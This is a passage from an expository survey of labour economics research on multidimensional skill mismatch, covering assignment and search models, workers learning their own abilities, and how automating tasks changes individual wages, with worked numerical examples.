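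Finally, the evidence that interpersonal skill is fixed is weak. In the 2017 draft, the estimated learning rate is 0.001 a month with a standard error of 0.006. A rate two standard errors higher, 0.013, would be faster than cognitive learning and would close half of a skill gap in about four and a half years. This upper bound is only a rough guide, because the rate cannot be negative. The estimate is imprecise because learning speeds are inferred from changes in the jobs men accept, and an interpersonal shortfall carries such a small penalty in the model that it seldom affects those choices.

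That low cost may be a result of poor measurement. If a self-esteem test is a noisy guide to how well someone deals with people, scores will be only loosely related to the jobs men hold, and interpersonal mismatch will look harmless. The category is also vague. Lise and Postel-Vinay note that other researchers call these skills "non-cognitive". Autor (2026) writes of that term in *Dimensions of skill*, "I still don't know what this means", although he thinks interpersonal skills matter greatly. The model could be re-estimated with a better measure, since the same survey contains Deming's measure of sociability and Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020) have published the article's data and code. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat the speed at which people learn interpersonal skills as unknown than as zero.

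## Which workers end up in which jobs, and how technology changes the pattern

Lise and Postel-Vinay let any number of workers hold the same type of job. Assignment models instead assume that each job goes to one worker, and economists use them to ask which arrangement of workers across jobs produces the most. Most of these models leave out search frictions.

### From one skill to two

Gary Becker solved the one-skill version of this problem in a 1973 article about marriage. As Safak (2020) restates it in *Matching Multidimensional Types*, when the two sides are complementary, total output is highest if the best match with the best, the next best with the next best, and so on. Suppose a worker with skill x produces x × y in a job with requirement y. With two workers (x₁ > x₂) and two jobs (y₁ > y₂), giving the better worker the more demanding job changes total output by

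(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂) − (x₁y₂ + x₂y₁) = (x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂),

which is always positive. Any arrangement that is out of order therefore contains a swap that raises output. The strength of the complementarity makes no difference. If every match produced twice as much, the best arrangement would be the same.

With two skills, the strength matters. Let output be

a · (cognitive skill × cognitive requirement) + b · (manual skill × manual requirement),

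where a and b measure how strong the complementarity is in each skill. Requirements here multiply skills, and there is no separate penalty for falling short. Anna has her original scores of 8 and 2, and Ben has 3 and 7. One employer has a job that requires 6 in both skills, and another has a job that requires 2 in both.

| | Anna gets the demanding job | Ben gets the demanding job |
|---|---|---|
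| Cognitive part of output | 54a | 34a |
| Manual part of output | 26b | 46b |
| Total if a = 1 and b = 0.5 | 67 | 57 |
| Total if a = 0.5 and b = 1 | 53 | 63 |

Becker's rule gives the demanding job to Anna if we apply it to cognitive skill and to Ben if we apply it to manual skill. We can't sort well on both skills, so the right choice depends on whether a is larger than b.

The conflict arises because workers have to sell their skills as a bundle. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, total output would be 77 if the demanding employer could buy cognitive work from Anna and manual work from Ben, while the other employer bought the rest. Technology can sometimes make such separate sales possible. *When workers skills become unbundled* (2022) studies this change using Swedish data on men's cognitive and non-cognitive skills.

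The same conflict can make a well-sorted market look badly sorted. In another of Safak's examples, ten workers have cognitive and social skills of 10 or 20, ten firms have requirements on the same scale, and the social match counts twice as much as the cognitive one. In the best arrangement, three of the five firms with low cognitive requirements employ workers with high cognitive skill, and three of the five with high cognitive requirements employ workers with low cognitive skill. A researcher who measured only cognitive skill might blame search frictions for these mismatches, although no other arrangement would produce more.

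### Lindenlaub's theory of sorting on two skills

Lindenlaub (2017), in *Sorting Multidimensional Types*, extends Becker's theory to a large competitive market in which workers differ in cognitive and manual skill and jobs differ in how much they require of each. Her December 2013 draft sets out the theory in full. Write xC and xM for a worker's skills, and yC and yM for the requirements of the job that the worker ends up in. Lindenlaub calls sorting positive when

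∂yC/∂xC > 0, ∂yM/∂xM > 0, and (∂yC/∂xC)(∂yM/∂xM) > (∂yC/∂xM)(∂yM/∂xC).

The first two conditions mean that a worker with more of one skill, and the same amount of the other, holds a job that requires more of that skill. The third means that the links between each skill and its own job requirement outweigh the links between each skill and the other requirement. Without the third condition, the best scientists might work in garages and the best mechanics in universities.

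Lindenlaub proves that sorting is positive if each skill complements its own requirement and neither complements the other's requirement. This holds however skills and requirements are distributed. Safak objects that the condition rules out many realistic cases. A surgeon's dexterity, for example, is presumably worth more in an operation that also requires more judgement. Lindenlaub allows some complementarity across skills when she assumes particular distributions, such as the normal.

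To find out exactly who works where, she uses the output function above and assumes that skills and requirements both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each job's requirements then turn out to be a weighted sum of its worker's two skills. Many sets of weights would fill every job, so wages have to settle which one occurs. A competitive employer pays a · yC for a little more cognitive skill and b · yM for a little more manual skill. Adding some of each must cost the same in either order, which requires

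a · ∂yC/∂xM = b · ∂yM/∂xC.

This picks out a single arrangement, and it depends on the ratio b/a.

If workers' two skills have the same correlation as jobs' two requirements, everyone gets a job that matches them exactly. Otherwise there are not enough jobs of the right kind. Suppose workers' skills are uncorrelated but jobs' requirements have a correlation of −0.6, so that employers want specialists. Lindenlaub's model then gives the results below, where the fit is the correlation between workers' skill and their jobs' requirement:

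| Manual relative to cognitive complementarity (b/a) | Cognitive fit | Manual fit | Job of a worker with scores of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 cognitive, 0.63 manual |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.77 cognitive, 0.49 manual |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 cognitive, 0.20 manual |

As cognitive complementarity strengthens relative to manual complementarity, workers' cognitive skills match their jobs' requirements more closely and their manual skills match them less closely. The versatile worker in the last column starts in a job that slightly underuses both skills and ends up in one that fits his cognitive skill perfectly but leaves most of his manual skill unused. Lindenlaub's example is a car worker who loses his assembly job to a machine and becomes a car salesman.

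Wages change as well. An extra unit of cognitive skill raises pay by a · yC, and workers with more cognitive skill hold jobs with a higher yC, so each unit adds more pay than the last. In the example, the pay for an extra unit of either cognitive or manual skill rises by 0.95 for every unit of that skill the worker already has. If b falls from 1 to 0.5 while a stays at 1, this increase becomes 0.98 for cognitive skill and 0.45 for manual skill. Most of the manual decline comes directly from the fall in b, and a little comes from looser sorting on manual skill.

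Inequality therefore grows between people with different cognitive skill and shrinks between people with different manual skill. Lindenlaub shows that this happens whenever jobs are more specialised than workers. Overall wage inequality can rise or fall. But if people with high cognitive skill are mostly at the top of the wage distribution and manual specialists are mostly lower down, wage gaps widen at the top and stop growing at the bottom, which economists call wage polarisation.

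### What the US estimates for the 1990s show

In a 2013 draft, Lindenlaub estimates the model using NLSY79 data on about 2,700 employed men and women a year. In that draft, cognitive complementarity rises from 2.73 to 3.14 between 1992 and 2000, or 15 percent, and manual complementarity falls from 1.50 to 0.90, or about 40 percent (she gives 41). The published article covers two decades and adds a younger cohort. In its abstract, she says only that cognitive complementarity rose strongly and manual complementarity fell.

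The draft's percentages are much less certain than they look. The standard errors are 0.61 and 1.05 for the two cognitive estimates and 0.72 and 0.80 for the two manual ones, so the cognitive and manual changes are both well within the margin of error. The jobs people held provide better evidence. The link between workers' cognitive skill and their jobs' cognitive requirements became tighter, and jobs' manual requirements came to depend more on workers' cognitive skill. These two changes are small but statistically significant, and they are in the direction the theory predicts.

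Lindenlaub also allows for technology that makes a skill more valuable by the same amount in every job. Google, for instance, helps both a secretary and a chief executive. Such a change doesn't move workers between jobs, because it doesn't affect which job suits each worker best. She estimates that this general value of cognitive skill rose from 2.80 to 4.74, with standard errors below 0.3, so this finding is far more secure.

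The two kinds of change affect wages differently. The variance of hourly wages rose by 145 percent in the data and by 126 percent in the model. The rise in the general value of skills would by itself have raised the variance by 119 percent, and the change in complementarity by only 7 percent. However, only the change in complementarity reproduces the growth of inequality at the top but not at the bottom. The model accounts for growth in inequality much better than for its level. In 1992, the actual variance was 6.7 times what the model produces, and Lindenlaub rescales the model's figure before comparing them. Workers with identical skills earn identical wages in the model, so it omits inequality that comes from luck with outside offers.

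For comparison, Lindenlaub estimates a version of the model with cognitive skill only. It overstates the rise in wage variance, at 220 percent, and predicts that nobody changes jobs in response to the new technology. It also implies that anyone with manual skill could lose out, but people with above-average scores in both skills, almost a fifth of the workforce, saw their real wages rise by 27 percent. Their cognitive skill protected them when manual skill lost value.

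The measurement of skills is a weak point. Lindenlaub infers them from degrees, apprenticeships and training, and finds a correlation of −0.21 between workers' cognitive and manual skill in 1992. Lise and Postel-Vinay's 2017 draft, which uses test scores for men from the same survey, has a correlation of 0.46. The difference matters because the amount of reallocation depends on how much workers' skills differ from what jobs require. The correlation between jobs' cognitive and manual requirements is −0.42, fairly close to Lindenlaub's figure for workers, so she expects little reallocation. If the true correlation between workers' skills is closer to 0.46, the same change in technology would move many more people to different jobs.

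### Which changes in technology move workers, and which only change their pay

Lindenlaub's explicit solution requires normal distributions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Semi nonparametric models of multidimensional matching*, allow skills and requirements to have any distribution but keep the same type of output function. Boerma, Ottolini and Tsyvinski (2026), in *Multidimensional Sorting*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, relax both assumptions. Instead of solving for who works where, they start from an existing arrangement and work out how a small change in technology alters it. They prove that, under standard technical conditions, the change always splits in exactly one way:

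Ȧ(x) = ∇ẇ(x) + C(x) · ṙ(x).

Ȧ is the change in what an extra unit of each skill would produce if everyone stayed in the same job. ∇ẇ is the change in what employers pay for an extra unit of each skill. ṙ describes how the person who takes over worker x's old job differs from x. C measures the complementarity between workers and jobs.

The split between pay changes and reallocation is unique because each part must meet its own restriction. Pay changes must fit together into one wage schedule, so adding cognitive skill and then manual skill must change pay by the same amount as adding them in the reverse order. Reallocation must fill every job that someone leaves. If the new technology raises the value of skills in a way that a wage schedule can match, only pay changes. Workers change jobs only in response to the part of the increase that no wage schedule can match.

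For example, suppose that C is 1 for each skill and 0 across skills, so the two skills are equally important and each complements only itself. Suppose also that skills are spread evenly in all directions around the average, as two uncorrelated normal distributions would be. A new technology raises the value of cognitive skill by 0.1 in jobs that manually skilled workers now hold. Call this change g, and let h be the change in the value of manual skill in jobs that cognitively skilled workers now hold, which is zero here. The pay effect is (g + h)/2 and the reallocation effect is (g − h)/2, so both are 0.05. Cognitively skilled workers take over some of the jobs of manually skilled ones, and people with both skills gain in pay. Only pay would change if h were also 0.1, while an h of −0.1 would move workers between jobs without changing anyone's pay.

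Stronger complementarity within each skill reduces reallocation, because employers lose more by hiring someone who differs from the current worker. Common types of worker tend to see their pay change, while rare types tend to change jobs.

One of Boerma and colleagues' results seems to contradict Lindenlaub because the two papers measure complementarity differently. Lindenlaub measures it between a worker and the job's requirements, while Boerma and colleagues measure it between a new worker and the person who held the job before. In their example with a simple output function, a rise in complementarity within one skill changes pay but moves nobody. When workers don't match their jobs exactly, however, a job's cognitive requirement reflects its holder's manual skill as well as cognitive skill. A rise in Lindenlaub's cognitive complementarity then also changes complementarity across skills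 in Boerma and colleagues' measure, and workers move. When everyone matches exactly, nobody moves in either account.

Boerma and colleagues also calculate how much output rises because workers change jobs. For small changes, the gain grows with the square of the reallocation, so moving workers adds little output when technology shifts modestly. In the earlier table, when b is halved, output is only 0.6 percent higher if everyone can change jobs than if everyone stays in place. When b falls almost to zero, the gain is about 5 percent. If moving is costly, it may be best for most workers to stay where they are until the change in technology is large.

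To apply the theory, Boerma and colleagues use census survey data on about 16 million Americans aged 25 to 60 between 2000 and 2019. They consider a hypothetical technology that makes cognitive skill more productive, especially for highly skilled people, and has no direct effect on manual skill. Pay for cognitive skill rises for everyone, and workers with strong cognitive skill take over jobs from workers with more manual skill. Pay for manual skill rises for people with high cognitive skill and falls for people with low cognitive skill. Many people with low cognitive skill end up in jobs that less skilled people used to hold, where their manual skill adds less.

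The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. The survey contains no skill tests, so Boerma and colleagues infer the ratio of a person's manual to cognitive skill from their occupation, and their overall skill level from their earnings. By this method, the average physician has 2.7 times as much manual skill as the average gardener, mainly because physicians earn eight times as much. The method also counts any pay that comes from licensing, bargaining or luck as skill.

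### Adding search frictions

Causes are much easier to identify in models without search frictions. Lindenlaub can trace a change in who works where to one ratio, and Boerma and colleagues can separate technology's effect on pay from its effect on jobs. These models also treat jobs as explicitly scarce, so a worker who moves into a better job displaces someone else. But nobody in them is unemployed, workers' skills stay the same, and workers change jobs instantly when technology changes. Mismatch exists only because the available jobs differ from the available workers, so the assignment of workers to jobs is already the best the economy can do. In Lise and Postel-Vinay's model, by contrast, better job offers would reduce mismatch.

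With search frictions, two identical workers can hold quite different jobs, so Lindenlaub's definition of sorting no longer works. *Multidimensional Sorting under Random Search* (Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay, 2023) compares whole distributions of jobs instead. It defines sorting between a skill and a job requirement as positive if, among workers whose other skills are equal, those with more of the skill are more likely to hold jobs above any given level of the requirement.

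Their model uses the same auction between employers as Lise and Postel-Vinay's, but workers' skills never change. An employer hires anyone with whom the match surplus is positive, so workers don't compete for a limited number of jobs, and Becker's result no longer holds. If there is only one skill and more demanding jobs always have a higher surplus, all workers prefer the same jobs and climb the same job ladder at the same speed, so there is no sorting even if skill and requirement are complementary.

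With two skills, workers disagree about which job is better. Suppose output is the sum of each skill times its requirement. Several workers hold jobs that require 5 in both skills, and get an offer of a job that requires 6 in cognitive skill and 2 in manual skill:

| Worker | Skills (cognitive, manual) | Output in current job | Output in new job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8, 2 | 50 | 52 | Moves |
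| Ben | 3, 7 | 50 | 32 | Stays |
| Clara | 9, 8 | 85 | 70 | Stays |
| Someone half as skilled as Anna | 4, 1 | 25 | 26 | Moves |

Clara has more cognitive skill than Anna but turns down the more cognitive job because it would waste her manual skill. The fourth worker is half as productive as Anna but makes the same choice as she does. Workers in this model therefore sort by comparative advantage, and someone who is better at everything doesn't necessarily hold a job that requires more of everything.

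Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay's 2016 draft gives the exact condition for positive sorting in the simplest case, in which jobs have two requirements, output is linear in each of them, and any job is better than unemployment. Sorting between cognitive skill and the cognitive requirement is positive if and only if extra cognitive skill makes a worker value the cognitive requirement more relative to the manual one. They call this condition single crossing. In the example, Anna would give up four points of manual requirement for one more point of cognitive requirement, and she would give up even more if she had more cognitive skill. Cognitive skill therefore leads to jobs with higher cognitive requirements (positive sorting) and lower manual requirements (negative sorting).

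In this simple case, sorting doesn't depend on which kinds of job are common, but it can once jobs have three or more requirements or workers choose unemployment over some jobs. Lise and Postel-Vinay's model has both features, so the sorting in their simulated careers depends partly on which jobs employers offer.

Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay simulate workers with two skills and then fit a one-skill model to the results. The one-skill model can show sorting where there is none and miss sorting that exists. It also tends to overstate mismatch, and the allocation of workers it identifies as best is so far from the true optimum that adopting it would cause sizeable losses.

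However, jobs are not scarce in Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay's model, so the model can't be used to study what happens when many displaced workers want the same jobs at once. If a machine takes over the same task in thousands of workplaces, a job move that would make sense for one displaced worker may be a poor choice if they all attempt it.

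## Mismatch from not knowing one's own abilities, and its lasting cost in wages

The search and assignment models described so far assume that workers know their own skills. *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch* (Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues, 2020) offers a rival theory of mismatch that drops this assumption. In its model, every occupation is open to every worker, and people end up in the wrong ones because they misjudge how well they can learn each skill. A school leaver who has never managed people or read a contract, for example, has little idea how good he might become at either. The December 2018 version (Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model in full.

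### Choosing an occupation on a mistaken belief

Guvenen and colleagues distinguish skills, which grow with work, from abilities, which are fixed and determine how fast a person learns each skill. Write A for a worker's ability in one skill and r for the occupation's requirement. Leaving out luck and depreciation, a year of work raises the skill by

A·r − r²/2 = A²/2 − (A − r)²/2.

A worker can learn more in a more demanding occupation, but the cost of training for it rises faster than the benefit. As the right side shows, he learns most when the requirement r equals his ability A, and learning falls with the square of the gap in either direction. The wage is the sum of the worker's skills at the end of the year, so the occupation where he learns the most also pays him the most, and a worker who knew his ability would choose r = A.

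Since workers don't know A, they choose the occupation whose requirement equals their best guess. Each year of work gives them a noisy signal of their ability, and they update the guess by Bayes' rule:

new guess = (λ × old guess + λₛ × signal) / (λ + λₛ).

Here λ is the precision of the old belief (the inverse of its variance) and λₛ is the precision of one year's signal. The new belief has precision λ + λₛ, so each further year's signal changes the belief less.

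Suppose Maya's ability in mathematics is 0.8 but she believes it is 0.4, and her belief is as precise as four years of signals. If every signal happens to equal 0.8, her guess after one year is (4 × 0.4 + 0.8)/5 = 0.48. The last column compares her with someone of equal ability who chose correctly from the start:

| Year of work | Her guess, and her occupation's requirement | Skill gained that year | Total skill missed so far |
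|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

By the tenth year Maya's occupation suits her fairly well, and the remaining mismatch reduces her learning by less than 0.01 a year. Her wage is still lower because of what she didn't learn earlier, and she never catches up unless skills depreciate.

Under Lise and Postel-Vinay's rule, a job that is too hard speeds up learning instead of slowing it.

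### Measuring mismatch with ranks

Guvenen and colleagues test the model on 1,992 men from the NLSY79, with work histories from 1978 to 2010. They treat early test scores as noisy measures of verbal, mathematical and social ability, and take occupations' requirements from O*NET. They convert everything to percentile ranks and calculate

mismatch = Σ ωₖ × |ability rankₖ − requirement rankₖ|,

with weights ω of 0.43 for verbal, 0.43 for mathematical and 0.12 for social mismatch.

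For example, a man at the 80th percentile in verbal ability, the 60th in mathematical and the 30th in social might hold an occupation whose requirements are at the 50th, 70th and 50th percentiles. His mismatch is 0.43 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.196. Of this, 0.129 is positive mismatch, because he is over-qualified in verbal skill, and 0.067 is negative mismatch, because he is under-qualified in the other two.

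The weights come from a principal component analysis of the gaps, so they do not measure how much each gap matters for pay. But equal weights gave similar results. Adding physical skill hardly improved wage predictions, which fits Lise and Postel-Vinay's finding that manual mismatch costs little.

### What mismatch costs, and for how long

Guvenen and colleagues then regress log wages on a man's mismatch in his current occupation, that mismatch multiplied by his years in the occupation, and his average mismatch in earlier occupations. They control for his average ability, the occupation's average requirement, education, experience and tenure. The estimated wage losses are:

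| Degree of mismatch | Current mismatch, after 10 years in the occupation | Mismatch in past occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile (well matched) | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 50th percentile | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| 90th percentile (badly matched) | 8.1% | 12.3% |

The wage gap between badly and well matched men is therefore 6.8 percent for current mismatch and 9.4 percent for past mismatch. Current mismatch lowers wages little at first and more each year, as expected if it slows learning. For a man with average values, past mismatch accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points of lost wages, which is inconsistent with a theory in which a bad match lowers wages only while it lasts.

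In the abstract of the published article, Guvenen and colleagues write that moving from the worst-matched to the best-matched tenth of workers can raise wages by 11 percent a year for the rest of a career. This means wages are 11 percent higher each year, not that they grow by 11 percent annually. In the body of the 2018 version, they instead give 11 percent as the increase in the average wage if all mismatch disappeared.

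The wage loss also depends on which skill is mismatched. Mismatch in mathematics lowers wages by about 5 percent at the start (again comparing the 90th and 10th percentiles), and the gap then narrows. Verbal mismatch has little effect at first but lowers wages by 13 percent after ten years. Guvenen and colleagues suggest that employers can observe mathematical ability immediately but discover verbal ability slowly.

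Past over-qualification and past under-qualification lower wages by similar amounts. This is evidence against the Ben-Porath model, which predicts that someone who once held a job that was too demanding will earn more later because they learned more there. It also fits poorly with Lise and Postel-Vinay's learning rule, which makes a similar prediction. But the regression that separates the two kinds of mismatch doesn't control for ability, and less able men are more likely to be under-qualified, so their low wages could reflect low ability instead of slow learning. Guvenen and colleagues partly address this by re-running their wage regressions with controls for everything constant about each man, which gives similar estimates.

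These wage results don't show why the men were mismatched. The wage equation follows from how people learn, and it would be the same if bad luck with job offers had put them in the wrong occupations.

### Which way workers move

The cause of mismatch has to be inferred from how people change occupations. About 16 percent of the men do so each year, and badly matched men are 3.4 percentage points more likely to do so than well matched ones. Badly matched men also tend to move in the direction that corrects the mismatch. On average, men who are heavily over-qualified in mathematics move to occupations that rank 28 percentiles higher in mathematical requirements, while heavily under-qualified men move down by 26 percentiles. The pattern is the same for verbal and social skills.

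The size of the move grows with the size of the mismatch. Guvenen and colleagues argue that this distinguishes the two theories, because under random search the correction would not depend on how mismatched the worker had been. That argument does not seem to hold for a model like Lise and Postel-Vinay's, where larger mismatches can lead to larger corrections even when workers know their abilities. Suppose a worker's ideal job requires a skill level of 0.6, offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and he accepts any offer closer to 0.6 than his current job. From a job that requires 0.5, he accepts offers between 0.5 and 0.7 and moves up by 0.1 on average. From a job that requires 0.3, he accepts offers between 0.3 and 0.9 and moves up by 0.3 on average.

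The effect of experience would better distinguish learning from random offers. If workers are learning about their own abilities, an experienced man's beliefs change less each year than a beginner's, so he should correct a smaller share of a given mismatch in one move. In the example with random offers, the share is the same at any age.

### Better offers or better information?

The two theories call for different remedies. If Lise and Postel-Vinay are right, a mismatched worker needs more offers from suitable employers, and he would learn nothing new from a skills test. If Guvenen and colleagues are right, suitable jobs are already open to him, and he needs a test, good advice or a chance to try unfamiliar work. This help is much more useful early in a career. Telling Maya her true ability at the start would save her 0.27 over ten years, but telling her after ten years would save her less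 than 0.01 a year.

The survey told the men only a broad range for their test ranks, such as the 20th to 40th percentile. Baley, Figueiredo and Ulbricht (2022), in *Mismatch Cycles*, test more directly whether people know their abilities, using a question in the same survey about the occupation people expect to hold in five years. If people know their skills, their test scores should not predict the errors in their forecasts. But when someone's measured skills exceed the requirements of the occupation they name by one point, the requirements of their actual occupation five years later are on average 0.56 points higher than those of the one they named. People who underestimate themselves tend to end up in more demanding work than they expected.

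The 0.56 figure probably overstates how poorly people know their own abilities. Both differences depend on the occupation a person names, so if the survey records it wrongly, or the person names a dream job, the two differences move together even if that person knows their own abilities perfectly. But to produce the whole effect, such errors would have to make up more than half of the variation in the gap between people's skills and the occupations they name. Some real ignorance therefore seems likely, although people may be misjudging the job market rather than themselves.

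If so, some of Lise and Postel-Vinay's learning rates may be too high. They infer that a man has gained cognitive skill when he starts taking more demanding jobs, but he may only have discovered a skill he already had. An experiment would distinguish between the theories far better than survey data can. It would give some workers their exact test ranks, give others more job offers, and then follow both groups.

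A third possibility is that nobody can know the quality of a match until the worker has spent time in the job. A skills test would then help less, because the worker lacks knowledge of the particular employer. Choi and Milone rely on this idea when they infer a fit score from how long jobs last. They estimate that a score 0.1 higher lowers the odds that a job ends in a given year by 48 percent. That figure partly reflects how they built the score, so the score's performance on workers outside the training data is better evidence. Given one job that ends and one that continues, a statistical model using tenure, calendar year, and worker and firm characteristics is right 73 percent of the time about which one ends. Adding the fit score raises this to 78 percent.

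Choi and Milone find that, with controls for everything constant about the worker and the firm, a fit score 0.1 higher goes with 2.3 percent higher pay in the first five years and almost no difference after that. Guvenen and colleagues instead find that the cost of mismatch grows over time. Choi and Milone's salaries are modelled estimates, and their fit score is also high for people who stay because leaving is costly, so Guvenen and colleagues' survey wages deserve more weight on this point.

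### Recessions and lost careers

In Baley and colleagues' model, workers become mismatched because they don't know their own abilities well, and search frictions prolong the mismatch. Workers direct their search to the kind of job they want, and they learn only about the skills they are using. Baley and colleagues define a career as a set of jobs that use skills in similar proportions, and by their measure 42 percent of job changes in the survey are career changes. Workers who start a new career know little about their ability in it and begin on the lowest rung.

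In a recession, employers dismiss under-qualified workers, so mismatch falls by about 1 percent among people who keep their jobs. Many of the dismissed workers then try new careers, and mismatch rises by 2.3 percent among people hired from unemployment, mostly because they are over-qualified. Overall mismatch falls slightly because many more people keep their jobs than are hired from unemployment.

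The model may also explain why losing a job can reduce earnings for so long. A worker forced out of his career earns 47 percent less after one year than he otherwise would have, 19 percent less after five years and 10 percent less after ten. Someone who loses a job but can stay in the same career suffers little lasting loss. Skills never fade in this model, so the long-run loss comes from having to start again. The model probably overstates this loss because it assumes that workers can't learn from success in one career about their ability in another, whereas Daniel could learn something about his ability at most kinds of desk work from his record in one office.

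Baley and colleagues also simulate a shock that forces 1 percent of the labour force out of their careers, as a stylised case of structural change. The shock brings no offsetting gain from ending bad matches, and productivity stays lower after unemployment has recovered. The loss appears in the industries that hire these workers, which the shock did not hit.

### Differences between countries, sexes and generations

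Whether mismatch lowers pay depends partly on the comparison. Iakovlev (2026), in *Skill vs Education Types of Labour Mismatch and Their Association with Earnings*, applies several measures of mismatch to about 72,600 workers in 26 countries, using PIAAC data from 2011 and 2012. Among workers in the same country and industry, the over-educated and over-skilled earn less than others, and the under-educated and under-skilled earn more. The premium for being under-skilled need not contradict Guvenen and colleagues, because Iakovlev holds workers' own education and test scores constant. An under-skilled worker therefore has a more demanding job than others with the same skills, and such jobs generally pay better. The data cover each person only once, so they cannot show whether the premium lasts.

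Education is also a poor substitute for skill in measuring mismatch. Countries with lower earnings tend to have a larger share of well-matched workers when matching is measured by education, but a smaller share by one of the skill measures. Even with a single measure, the share of British workers counted as over-educated ranges from 5 to 29 percent depending on the cut-off.

Differences between men and women suggest that mismatch has causes other than bad luck or not knowing one's own abilities. *Occupational Skill Mismatch* (Addison, Chen and Ozturk, 2020) applies an index like Guvenen and colleagues' to the NLSY79 and to a survey that began in 1997. College-educated women are more likely to be mismatched than college-educated men, and this explains a substantial part of the pay gap between them. In the younger generation, women are better matched on average than their predecessors, while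 college-educated men are worse matched. Mismatch is also greater among people with children and in occupations with more flexibility. A mother who takes a less demanding job for its hours may know her abilities well and have other offers. To be better matched, she would need a demanding job with better hours, and neither a skills test nor more offers of the usual kind would give her one.

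## What happens to wages when machines take over some of a job's tasks

Automation changes what an occupation requires, which Guvenen and colleagues, like Lise and Postel-Vinay, treat as fixed. When a machine takes over one task, the people in the job spend more of their time on the others, and someone who suited the old mix may not suit the new one. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, call this shift job transformation and estimate how it affects individual workers' wages.

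Jobs have changed this way before. Freund and Mann cite James Bessen's study of weavers at a Massachusetts textile company. Handloom weavers performed 14 of the 17 tasks on Bessen's list. By 1883, power-loom weavers performed nine, two of them less often than before, and spent more of their time fixing mechanical problems.

### How a job's tasks determine the wage

In the model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and producing anything requires all of them. Output is

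Y = X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × X₃^α₃ × …,

where each X is the amount of one task and the exponents α add up to 1. Machines do some tasks and the worker does the rest. Workers have a fixed skill in each task and divide their time among the tasks they perform. With this production function, the best division gives each task the same share of time however good or bad the worker is at it. That share is the task weight, A, so the weights in each job add up to 1. The log wage is

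ln w = μ + Σ Aₖsₖ + ε,

where s is the worker's skill in a task, measured in logs, and ε is a random shock. The occupation term μ depends on the machines the occupation uses and the price of what it produces.

This is Lazear's weighted sum of skills again, in logs and with many more skills, so nobody is under-qualified. Workers can enter any occupation and choose according to wages and personal taste. Freund and Mann estimate that a 1 percent lower wage in an occupation reduces a worker's odds of choosing it by about 5 percent.

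When a machine takes over a task with weight A\*, that weight drops to zero, and each remaining weight is divided by 1 − A\* so that the weights again add up to 1. This rescaling matters only because jobs combine several tasks; if each job had only one task, as in Roy's community of fishers and hunters, a worker whose task was automated would have no other tasks to turn to.

### Two workers in the same job

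Freund and Mann illustrate the change with a job whose five task weights are 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. A machine takes over the first task. The table adds invented names for the tasks and two invented workers:

| Task | Weight before | Weight after | Eva's skill | Felix's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing records | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Repairing equipment | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Serving customers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
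| Training colleagues | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coordinating projects | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Before automation, Eva's weighted skill is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.56. Felix's is also 0.56, so they earn the same. After automation, Eva's falls to 0.45 and Felix's rises to 0.65. If the occupation term stays the same, her wage falls by about 10 percent and his rises by about 9 percent. Their skills have the same simple average, so a one-skill model would not show this difference.

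The general formula is

Δ ln w = Δμ + A\* × (Σ A′ₖsₖ − s\*),

where A′ are the new weights and s\* is the worker's skill in the automated task. The second term is job transformation. It multiplies the job's exposure, A\*, by the difference between the worker's skill in the remaining tasks and in the automated one. For Eva, this is 0.2 × (0.45 − 1.0) = −0.11, and for Felix it is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.2) = 0.09.

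The first term, Δμ, is the same for everyone in the occupation. It equals

Δμ = [A\*/(1 − A\*)] × (z − ln r + m) + price effect,

where z is the log of the machine's productivity at the task, r is the cost of renting it, and m is the old occupation term before prices. The first part combines two opposing forces: the machine takes a share of the revenue that used to pay for human work, but it also lets each worker produce more. The result is positive only if the machine is productive enough for its cost. The price effect arises because an occupation that produces more has to sell its output more cheaply. If Δμ were −0.05, Eva's log wage would fall by 0.16 and Felix's would still rise by 0.04. If it were 0.15, both would gain.

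Machines often take over only part of a task. If they take over half of the record processing, its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the other weights rise by a ninth. Eva then loses 0.05 and Felix gains 0.04. In the model, each worker has one skill level for the whole task, so Eva is equally good at the half that remains. Someone who excels at routine entries but struggles with the unusual ones would lose more.

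### Inferring skills from wages and job choices

To apply the formula, Freund and Mann need the task weights of real occupations and the skills of real workers. They start with about 19,000 task statements from O\*NET, each specific to an occupation. They use a language model to extract the core activity and up to five required skills from each statement. They convert the skill descriptions into numerical vectors and group similar ones into 38 clusters, such as "processing and analyzing records". Grouping the statements by their wording had worked badly, because it put treating patients in a hospital together with reporting accidents to hospital staff.

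Another language model then writes a time diary for each of 93 groups of occupations, dividing a typical worker's time among the 38 tasks. In the theory, a task's weight equals its share of the worker's time, so the diaries give the weights directly. Freund and Mann (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, found only two occupations where one task takes up more than half of the time, so nearly all jobs are bundles of tasks.

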